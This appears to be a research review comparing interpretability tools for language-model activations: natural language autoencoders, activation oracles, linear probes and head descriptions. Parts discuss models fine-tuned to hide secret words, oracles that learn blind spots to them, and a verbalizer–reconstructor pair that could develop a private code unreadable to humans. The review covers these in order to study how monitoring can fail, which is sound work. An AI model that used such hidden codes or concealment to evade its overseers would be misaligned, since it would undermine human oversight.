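If both models begin as plain copies of the subject model, the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense and the reconstructor has nothing useful to learn from. The researchers therefore start with ordinary supervised training.

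They cut texts off at random points and save the activation at the last token. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes a short analysis of each truncated text. The verbalizer learns to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these analyses summaries, but they prompt Claude to identify the four or five features of the text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. In one example, the text breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude notes that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing. Claude has no access to the activation, so it is guessing what the subject model represents. The verbalizer starts by imitating those guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

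#### The reinforcement-learning step

After the warm start, the two models train together without any more summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer samples several explanations, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. The verbalizer's reward is based on the negative of the squared distance:

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖²

Suppose three explanations of the same activation lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The rewards are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, with a mean of −0.2. Training makes the first explanation more likely because its reward is above the mean, and makes the last one less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from these explanations by regression, with the original activation as the target.

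This reward does not require the text to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code, with strings of odd words that only the reconstructor can decode. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The warm start helps keep the explanations in normal English, as does a penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbalizer.

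The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The researchers tested for a private code by altering the explanations before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on what the text means, because a code based on particular words or their order shouldn't survive a translation.

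It is less clear how much more the explanations reveal after reinforcement learning. The researchers used five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only a little. Accuracy on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so the verbalizer had evidently learned most of what that test required from the warm start. The writing got worse during training, and the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat.

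#### Turning an edited description into a direction

The reconstructor also lets researchers change a description and see whether the subject model's behaviour changes with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

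The researchers edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

Whatever the two reconstructions have in common cancels out, leaving a direction that points from the rabbit version to the mouse version. The researchers added this direction to the residual stream at the line break:

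h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough (α of at least 0.5), the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The success shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that affects the model. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", since pushing the activation towards "mouse" might produce that word whatever the activation originally contained. The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

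In another experiment, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number when the prompt asked for an odd one but rewarded even ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting direction to the stream. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a comparable random direction. Since the edit didn't put the desired answer into the text, this is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

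### From whole layers to single heads

A head's output is a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so a researcher could insert it into any of these describers. No study seems to have done this to produce sentences from a single head's output, or to have trained a model to describe its own heads, but the search was limited and may have missed one.

Some related work comes close to this approach. *Memory Injections* (2023) applies vocabulary projection to a single head's output. This gives a list of likely tokens for one activation, not a sentence, and has the same weakness as in MAPS. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and uses heads to interpret other internal vectors instead of interpreting the heads themselves. It adds up the OV matrices of selected heads and applies the result to those vectors to reveal what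 they contain.

In early experiments, Li and colleagues trained describers on features from outside the residual stream, and the describers struggled. This is a discouraging sign for describing heads, though they don't identify which parts of the model the features came from, so heads may or may not have been included. They suspect that a vector has to be inserted into the same kind of location it came from, and word vectors enter the model in the residual stream.

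An NLA will probably have trouble describing a single head's output, because it is trained on whole activations at one layer. The open NLA for Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 53, and with 64 heads in each layer, more than 3,000 heads have written to the residual stream by that point. Even a description with an FVE of 0.7 could omit everything that one of those heads contributed. Inserting the head's output alone would isolate its contribution, but would give the verbalizer a kind of vector it was not trained on.

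NLAs also rescale every activation to the same length before insertion, so a head's output would reach the verbalizer at the same strength whether the head wrote almost nothing or a great deal. Since many heads are inactive on any given text, the verbalizer would often receive an enlarged copy of something that has no effect on the model, and it would probably still produce a fluent explanation. A researcher would have to record the original length separately and discard the weakest outputs.

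The low dimension of a head's output might make the task easier. A head produces a vector of often 64 or 128 numbers, which W_O then expands to the full width of the stream, so all of that head's outputs lie within at most that many dimensions. In Pepper and colleagues' experiments, an adapter with a full matrix worked best on vectors that varied mainly within about 200 dimensions, so the same design might suit a single head. The adapter would still need labelled examples of that head's outputs.

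#### Describing differences between activations

An NLA is not trained on the outputs of attention heads or on differences between two activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models.

The first test used analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". It added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the activation for "man". The verbalizer named the missing word, here "queen", in 80% to 87% of descriptions, depending on the model. It almost never mentioned the subtracted word. For analogies where the activation for "woman" alone would never have produced the right answer, the verbalizer still named that answer in 77% to 82% of descriptions.

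This shows that a verbalizer can read a combination of activations that no single text produced. But the combination still resembles an ordinary activation in that it contains the component all of a model's activations share. Adding two activations and subtracting a third leaves one copy of that component, while subtracting one activation from another removes it. A head's output is only one of the terms that add up to an activation, so it probably lacks much of the shared component too, which makes it more like a plain difference than like this combination.

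To test these, Blasi Núñez and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide a secret word, with 20 fine-tuned versions of each original model. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same neutral prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and had the NLA describe the difference. At the best token positions, at least one of four descriptions named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. At positions within the user's prompt, the success rate for a given model was mostly below 30%. The verbalizer also mentioned "book" and "song" for nearly every model, so its success on those two words is little evidence that it detected the secret.

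Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma-3-12B. The researchers kept the reconstruction reward and added a bonus when the description contained the right word. For models with secret words that were not used in training, the share of descriptions naming the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% in Gemma-3-12B. An NLA would probably need similar training to describe head outputs reliably. The reconstruction reward requires no labels, so researchers could in principle apply it to head outputs.

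#### Describing what a stack of layers adds

Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes a natural language transcoder, which adapts the NLA to describe a change instead of a state. The verbalizer receives the difference between the residual stream after a stack of layers and the stream before it:

Δh = h_M − h_N

where N is the layer before the stack and M is the last layer in it. The reconstructor then has to rebuild that difference from the text. Because each head and MLP adds its output to the stream, Δh is the sum of everything the heads and MLPs in the stack wrote at that position. A single head's output is one term in this sum, which makes the transcoder the closest existing relative of a verbalizer for heads.

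Hao has trained one so far, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with all 24 layers as the stack. The FVE was 0.119 after the warm start and 0.503 after reinforcement learning. Hao then checked 100 explanations for whether they predicted a plausible next word and whether they correctly identified which tokens the layers had made more or less likely:

| | Token changes correct | Token changes wrong |
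|---|---|---|
| Prediction plausible | 20 | 28 |
| Prediction implausible | 28 | 24 |

Only 48 of the 100 explanations were right about the token changes, the part that describes what the layers did. In one frequent mistake, the verbalizer treated a token's place among the model's top predictions as evidence that the layers had promoted it, when they had actually made it less likely.

The same mistake would be serious for a head. If the model is about to write "Paris", a verbalizer might describe a head as promoting "Paris" even if the head was suppressing it. MAPS found heads that suppress particular tokens. A larger model might do better, and Hao plans to repeat the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

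A transcoder for a single head would also leave out where the head attended. To describe both of the head's circuits, it would need the attention weights, or the vectors at the most heavily weighted positions, as additional input.

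## Descriptions and linear probes compared

Researchers have used linear probes on single heads for longer than they have used verbalizers. A probe is tested on a question with a known correct answer, so its results are a natural standard for judging a description. When researchers have run both on the same vectors, the probe has usually done at least as well, though nearly all of those comparisons use the residual stream.

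### One probe for every head

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, gave LLaMA-7B questions that invite common misconceptions, each followed by a true or a false answer. They trained a separate linear probe on the last-token output of each of the 1,024 heads to tell true answers from false ones. Plotting the probes' accuracy by layer and head shows where the distinction is easy to read. Accuracy varied widely, and the best probe was right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

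Such a map is cheap to make. One run of the subject model on a text yields the outputs of all its heads, and each probe has only 129 adjustable numbers: 128 weights and the constant b. The probes are this small because they read the head's averaged value vector, z, before W_O expands it to the width of the residual stream. Probing at that point loses nothing, because a probe on the full output computes

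w · (W_O z) = (W_Oᵀ w) · z

and the right-hand side is just a probe on z with different weights.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same set-up on models that process both video and text. Its stories take place on a small grid with three rooms and two characters. In some, a closed door hides an event from one character, who then has a false belief. The probes had to detect whether a statement matched what that character could know. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many heads from the middle layers onwards did this accurately, but probes on heads in the first layers did not.

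As with the scores for head descriptions, some entries in such a map will be high by luck. If 1,000 heads carry no information about a property, about eight of their probes will score 70% or more on 40 test examples. Li, Liu and colleagues had only 148 stories for training and validating their probes, so the ranking of their best heads is probably less reliable than the broad pattern by depth. Anyone who picks heads from such a map should measure the heads' accuracy again on new examples.

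Probing whole components shows how attention compares with the rest of the layer. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes on the combined attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of three models to classify how two words are related, such as opposites ("happy" and "sad") or a general term and a specific one ("animal" and "dog"). In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on the residual stream ranged from 0.66 for pairs whose second word is the more general to 0.91 for opposites. The signal was weaker in the attention output than in the MLP output or the residual stream. Even perfect descriptions of every head would therefore miss much of what the model represents about these relations.

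Diera and Scherp also summarise depth with a "centre of mass", the average layer number weighted by accuracy, and find it near the middle of the model for every relation. This average is much less informative than the full curve of accuracy by layer, because it is near the middle whenever accuracy is fairly even across layers. If accuracy is 0.7 in each of the first four layers and 0.9 in the fifth and last, the centre of mass is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the last layer is clearly the best.

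### What a high accuracy leaves open

A probe can score well because the activation makes a property easy to read, or because the probe has memorised an answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "ran" always 3. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. They then define

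selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares two probes of ELMo, an older language model, with part-of-speech tagging as the real task. A linear probe and a small neural network both reached about 97% accuracy. Selectivity, the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones, was about 26 points for the linear probe and less than 5 for the network. The network could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97% is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

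A control task detects memorisation only if the same items appear in both training and testing. Diera and Scherp instead guarded against memorisation by making sure that no word in their test pairs occurred in a training pair.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A head could write a property along a direction that no later layer reads. A probe would find the property, but ablating that direction would not change the model's output.

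Nor does a probe's direction have to be the direction along which the property varies. Suppose s is +1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent, n is random noise, and the activation is

x = (s + n, n)

The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves s. Its weights are (1, −1), even though the second number contains nothing about the property. The difference in means, the average activation with the property minus the average without it, is (2, 0). Unlike the probe's weights, it points only along the first number, which carries the property.

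The distinction matters when researchers use a direction to change a model's behaviour. Li, Patel and colleagues shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes and found that shifting along the difference in means worked better than shifting along the probes' weights. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the shift raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. This is good evidence that later layers respond to what those heads write, but weaker evidence that the model relies on this information when nobody intervenes. Ablation tests that reliance more directly.

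Diera and Scherp removed and inserted sparse-autoencoder features linked to each word relation, and in Llama this reliably changed the probe's output. They measured the effect only on the probe and make no claim about the model's own predictions.

### Choosing a feature by its description

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most direct tests of a description against labelled data. It used 500 concepts from the written labels of sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma models. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the benchmark measured how well each method distinguished them using the residual stream.

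The sparse autoencoder's score came from the feature whose label named the concept. The rival methods learned a direction from labelled texts. The score was AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| How the researchers chose the direction | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means of labelled texts | 0.94 |
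| Linear probe trained on labelled texts | 0.94 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature that best separates labelled texts | 0.92 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.70 |

The last two rows use the same features and differ only in how one is chosen. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from relying on the description to choose. The autoencoder usually had a feature that could detect the concept nearly as well as a trained probe, but it was often not the feature whose label matched the concept.

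AxBench also tested whether adding each direction to the stream made the model write about the concept. The probes' directions did worse than the labelled features, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either. As the example with noise suggests, a direction can be poor for controlling the model even if it detects the concept very well.

### A verbalizer and a probe on the same vectors

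In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) compared free-text descriptions with probes on single activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The verbalizer that wrote the descriptions learned from reconstruction, much as a natural language autoencoder does. To check whether the descriptions were specific, Chalnev described 1,000 activations, turned each description back into a vector and looked for the closest original, which was the right one in 95.7% of cases.

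That sounds like very high accuracy, but Chalnev reads it as mostly a sign that the two trained models work together. The classification results are a better guide to what the text contains. For each dataset, Chalnev trained a linear probe on the activations and had GPT-5 answer the same yes-or-no question from the verbalizer's description. These are the accuracies for the activation at the last token:

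| Question | Linear probe | Description read by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the gender of the person in a biography? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is the news story about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the text in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |
| Which language, after multilingual training? | 99.5% | 78.5% |

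The linear probe scores about 10 points higher than the descriptions on average, excluding language, for which the first verbalizer had only English examples. The gap is smallest for sport and tense and largest for gender and sentiment. This fits the verbalizer's typical mistakes, which get the situation right but the details wrong. For a story in which Alice gives Bob some apples, for example, it described Sarah giving away marbles.

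The comparison favors the probes by design. Each probe was trained on labelled examples of the exact question it was tested on, while the verbalizer had to fit everything worth mentioning into 128 tokens without access to the questions GPT-5 would be asked. Part of the 10-point gap comes from not choosing a question in advance. When the question is known beforehand, Chalnev recommends training a probe.

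In a second test, Chalnev gave the subject model arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, the verbalizer's description never contained the exact number. It contained the right first digit in 52% of cases, but many of those matches were probably luck, because the verbalizer tended to write 5, 10, 12 or 15 whatever the answer was. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time.

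The information was evidently available at that position, but the verbalizer's output did not include it. It is less certain that the subject model had already computed the answer. The post does not explain how Chalnev divided the sums between training and testing, and the probe could have memorised their first digits if the same sums appeared in both. A control task that assigns each sum a random digit would show whether the probe could do this.

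Denamganaï's draft *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why picking the right activation is an easy test. It uses a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and measures which of two descriptions the reconstructor places closer to an activation. The original description was closer than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original was closer only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes chance.

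A description with one false claim retrieved its own activation from among 40 candidates roughly 95% of the time, about as often as the original did. A retrieval score like Chalnev's can therefore be high even when many details are wrong.

### Activation oracles and probes

Activation oracles answer a specific question, so they should lose less information than a general description does. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles directly on a set of difficult tasks about models' written reasoning. These oracles could usually match linear probes but never significantly beat them. Bauer and colleagues call this observation very consistent, though they don't give figures for each task.

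An oracle has billions of parameters and a linear probe has a few thousand. On the tasks where they tied, the oracle's extra flexibility gave it no advantage over the probe's weighted sum. That flexibility also makes an oracle's successes harder to interpret, for the reason Hewitt and Liang gave about neural-network probes. An oracle that recovers the numbers in a sum can add them itself, so a correct total doesn't show that the model had computed it.

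Oracles without such narrow training have performed worse. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released oracles for Qwen3 and found that they gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confident but made-up answers when a question required detail. High scores can also be misleading, since *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a reader without access to the activations can do well on the usual benchmarks.

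Some of the low scores come from how researchers measured them. When the original oracle was tested on detecting sycophancy (answers that flatter the user), its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, but Bauer and colleagues found that its AUC was 0.83. The oracle tended to answer "No" to everything, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability on the texts where "Yes" was correct.

A linear probe avoids this problem because training sets its constant b, which shifts the threshold between yes and no to suit the dataset. An oracle has no such adjustment. If its scores for "Yes" minus "No" are −1 and −2 on two sycophantic texts and −4 and −5 on two ordinary ones, it outputs "No" for all four and is right on only the ordinary ones. Adding 3 to every score would make all four answers correct. Comparing accuracies therefore puts the oracle at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it reads the activation.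 Chalnev's figures may have the same problem, since only the probes could be adjusted to each dataset.

The number of activations also matters. Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to abandon its current line of reasoning. On a scale up to 5, the original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B got from reading the full text. Comparing a probe that receives one activation with an oracle that receives 50, or the reverse, would therefore be meaningless.

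### Concepts that an oracle learns not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a case where more training on the right kind of activation made an oracle worse instead of better. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from these copies and asked each oracle to name the secret word.

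One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". These are the results for the models that gave helpful hints and had no other fine-tuning data:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

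The blind spot depends on the oracle's training. When a subject model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on subject models that refused to give hints, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

Bersia and Gaintseva used linear probes to locate where the oracle loses the word. When the subject models gave hints, a probe on a late layer of the "leaf" oracle identified which of the five secrets the injected activations came from with 93% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. But projecting the same layer into the vocabulary typically ranked "leaf" 8,788th among the possible tokens, compared with third in the oracle trained on the original model. The oracle seemed to contain the information without expressing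 it in its output.

The probe result is less secure than it looks because fine-tuning leaves many traces in a model, and a probe might use them to recognise which copy produced the activations without detecting the secret word. Probes on the subject models support this suspicion, since they identified the secret more than 98% of the time even when the model was answering questions such as "What is 15 times 27?" Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that these probes were trained and tested on the same fine-tuned copies.

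In a version of Hewitt and Liang's control task, researchers could assign the five words to the fine-tuned copies at random and retrain the probes. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the probes would be recognising the copies rather than the words.

An intervention gives better evidence. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word more than removing it from any other range did, so something the oracle learned in those layers was suppressing the word.

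This probably happened because the secret was always in the background during training. If every activation contains a trace of "leaf" and no question has "leaf" as its answer, an oracle can learn to ignore it without doing worse in training. A linear probe trained to detect "leaf" could not develop this fault, because it is rewarded for detecting the word. So an oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

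### The methods side by side

| Method | Labels needed | Range of answers | Cost | Available control | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled texts for each property | Only the chosen labels | One run per text, then a small fit | Control task, new test texts | Detects something that merely goes with the property |
| Feature chosen by its description | None from the user | The features in the collection | High to train the autoencoder, then low | Labelled texts, as in AxBench | The label belongs to the wrong feature |
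| Head description | None | Any sentence | A few calls to a language model per head | New texts, ablation | Leaves out the head's other behaviours |
| Activation oracle | About a million training examples, many generated automatically | Any answer to any question | About 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model | Repeated sampling, a probe on the same vector | Vague answers, inventions, blind spots |
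| Verbalizer trained by reconstruction | Texts for a warm start only | Free text | Up to days on many processors | Rival descriptions with one false claim | Right topic, wrong details |

The training figures for oracles come from Karvonen and colleagues. Probes also cost less to run, because they reuse activations that the subject model has already computed, while a describer has to generate text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with language models that read the prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes, some of which were more complex than linear probes, had comparable error rates at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

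Repeated sampling is the easiest control to run on an oracle. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Checking for agreement helps filter out invented answers, but it can't help with a blind spot, which affects every sample.

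### When a description is worth the lower accuracy

As Feldhus and Kopf argue, an open-ended description is worth using when nobody knows which property to label. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) make a similar case against probes in *LatentQA*. To find a hidden word with probes, a researcher would need a list of candidate words and examples of each, but would need neither with an oracle.

In another example, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, ran it and the original on the same harmless prompt, and gave an oracle the difference between the activations. The oracle could identify finance as the subject of the fine-tuning, although the prompt had nothing to do with money. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, are much more critical of oracles but report a similar success. They added a faint "pirate" direction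 to a model's activations, and the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing, while a language model that read the same writing detected no difference.

A search can also succeed despite errors that would ruin a measurement. Suppose a verbalizer mentions a property in only 10% of the descriptions where it should. It would be useless as a detector, but someone who reads 50 such descriptions has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of seeing the property mentioned at least once, if the omissions are independent. They won't be independent if the verbalizer systematically overlooks that property.

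The same 50 descriptions will contain false claims, so any property they mention still needs to be tested. The sensible next step is to collect labelled texts for that property and train a probe. This way, labels are needed only for properties that the descriptions have already mentioned. If the question is known from the start, or if somebody has to check millions of texts for the same property, the descriptions add work and errors for no benefit.

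### The missing comparison for heads

No published study seems to compare written descriptions with linear probes on the same heads. One difficulty is that they predict in opposite directions. A description is used to predict what the head will do on a given text, while a probe uses the head's output to predict something about the text. The two can be compared if the description supplies the property that the probe has to detect.

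Pythia 6.9B would be a convenient subject model, because Elhelo and Geva have already run their description pipeline on all its heads. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose a few hundred described heads without looking at how they behave on text. For each one, collect 1,000 texts, half with the property that the description names and half without it. People should check a sample of the labels.
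2. Score each text by how strongly the head promotes the tokens named in the description. This requires no training, so its AUC measures how good a detector the description provides by itself.
3. Train a linear probe on the same head's output, using half of the texts, and measure its AUC on the other half. Keep the key words in the two halves separate, so that the probe cannot memorise them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with descriptions of other heads in the same layer.
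5. Ablate the head on texts with and without the property, and compare how much the model's predictions change.

If the untrained score and the probe both do well, and do better with the head's own description than with others, the description is accurate and specific. If the probe does well but the untrained score is near 0.5, the head's output carries the property, but the description is wrong about how the head expresses it. If every head in the layer does equally well with every description, the property is common in that layer, and the description gives little information about this head. The ablation would distinguish heads that the model relies on from heads that only carry the information.

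Training the probe on 10, 30, 100 and 500 labelled texts would show how many labels it needs to beat the untrained score, as it should at some point. That number measures how much labelling the description saves. A description that a probe can beat after ten examples saves almost no work, while one that still scores higher than a probe trained on 500 would be useful even when the property is known.

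## Whether a description reports the activation or the input text

Suppose a researcher takes the activation at the last word of "We spent the summer in Paris", inserts it into a verbalizer and asks which country the text is about. The verbalizer answers "France". The activation may contain the country because the subject model had already inferred it. Or the activation may contain only "Paris", and the verbalizer, which is also a language model, may have supplied the country from its own training. In the second case the answer would be correct, but the researcher could have got it by reading the sentence.

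Researchers call the second route text inversion: the verbalizer rebuilds some of the input text from the activation and answers from that text. What they want from a verbalizer is privileged information, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, define as information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their paper first appeared in September 2025 under a slightly different title, *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*

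### Three controls

The simplest control is to give the verbalizer the sentence and the question but no activation. If it answers "France" as often as it does with the activation, that answer is not evidence that the activation added anything. The verbalizer may still have used the activation when it had one, but the question is too easy to test this because the verbalizer can answer it from the sentence alone.

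Another control keeps the question but inserts an activation from a different input, such as a sentence about Cairo. If the verbalizer still answers "France", it is not using the activation, and if it answers "Egypt", it is using the activation, though perhaps only to recover the word "Cairo". Similarly, Denamganaï found that a description always fits its own activation better than descriptions of other activations do. This rules out generic descriptions but, like the control, does not rule out text inversion.

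The last control uses a describer from another model family, which has learned somewhat different facts. If the answers change when only the describer is changed, they come at least partly from the describer. This control works only if the second describer can read the first model's vectors.

All these controls are more informative when the subject model and the describer have learned different facts. If fine-tuning had taught the subject model that Paris is in Italy, and the describer had learned that it is in France, the answer "Italy" could only have come from the subject model.

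### Questions that the text already answers

Li and colleagues ran the text-only control on six sets of factual questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers. Each item links a subject to an answer, such as the United States to the dollar. They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation and requires no training. The verbalizer from *LatentQA*, which they fine-tuned, answers questions about the activations at every position in a text. For the control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text followed by the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within the first 20 tokens.

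These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the two verbalizers' scores averaged over layers 1 to 15:

| Question | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
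| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On average, the activations gave the trained verbalizer no advantage over the text. With Ministral-8B, the text-only score was higher, at 0.68 against 0.61. Patchscopes did much worse in both models, even though it produces one answer for every layer of the describer and counts as correct if any one of them is right.

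The trained verbalizer beat the text-only control on both athlete questions. The 20-token limit may explain this, because the verbalizer learned in training to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may run out of tokens before it reaches the answer.

For the cross-family control, Li and colleagues trained Ministral to answer questions about Llama's activations. At layer 15, Ministral's scores on the six sets averaged 0.08, compared with 0.61 when Llama read its own activations. Ministral can answer such questions from the text, so it evidently failed to recover enough of the text from Llama's activations. The test therefore shows that reading another family's activations is hard, but Ministral gave too few correct answers to show which model's knowledge they came from.

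Denamganaï describes an experiment on natural language autoencoders by Anurin (2026), in which one model's reconstructor received descriptions written by another model's verbalizer. The reconstructions got worse, but only by roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of what the reconstructor needs is therefore not specific to one model, and Anurin concludes that the descriptions are largely summaries of the preceding text.

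### Rebuilding the text

Text inversion is possible only if the activations contain enough information about the text. Li and colleagues tested this by training a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input text from layer-15 activations. They then gave the reconstructed text, without any activations, to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the same six sets of questions.

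When the inverter received the activations at every position, Llama's answers from the rebuilt text averaged 0.64, slightly above the trained verbalizer's 0.61 at the same layer. The paper's claim that inversion always wins under these conditions is too strong, since the verbalizer scored higher on athletes' positions (0.68 against 0.58) and sports (0.83 against 0.76). With a single activation, Llama's answers from the better of two inverters averaged 0.31. Patchscopes scored about 0.1 when limited to one attempt from the same layer.

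These results show that a verbalizer could have answered most of the questions by text inversion, but not that it did, since a verbalizer that read "France" directly from the activation would have scored the same.

### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and three other attributes, and fine-tuned the subject model on their biographies. The verbalizer had never seen these people. In one version of this dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes match what a name suggests, so the verbalizer might guess Italy from an Italian-sounding name. A second version shuffles the attributes among the people, and a third uses made-up attributes.

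Li and colleagues also trained verbalizers on the made-up facts and tested them on two subject models, one that had learned the same facts and one that had not. These are the average scores over the six attributes:

| Facts the subject model learned | Facts the verbalizer learned | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the names | None | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | None | 0.12 | 0.04 |
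| Made up | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made up | The same ones | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| None | Made up | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Shuffling the attributes removed most of the trained verbalizer's success, so its earlier answers had mainly been based on names. When it was given activations from the shuffled model, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the verbalizers. A verbalizer that had learned the facts scored about as well when the subject model had never learned them as when it had. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero in the last row. That is slightly too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in this part of the experiment, so even a random guess would sometimes be right. But the subject model's knowledge should have made some difference to the score, and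 the averages show none.

The zeros in the third row are weaker evidence. A verbalizer can't report what an activation doesn't contain, and a linear probe trained directly on the activations for the made-up facts averaged only 0.25. The subject model may retrieve someone's favourite food only in its later layers, or only when the text requires it. The made-up attributes are also words that weren't in the verbalizer's training data, so it would have had to spell out an unknown name from a vector.

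### One text, several hidden words

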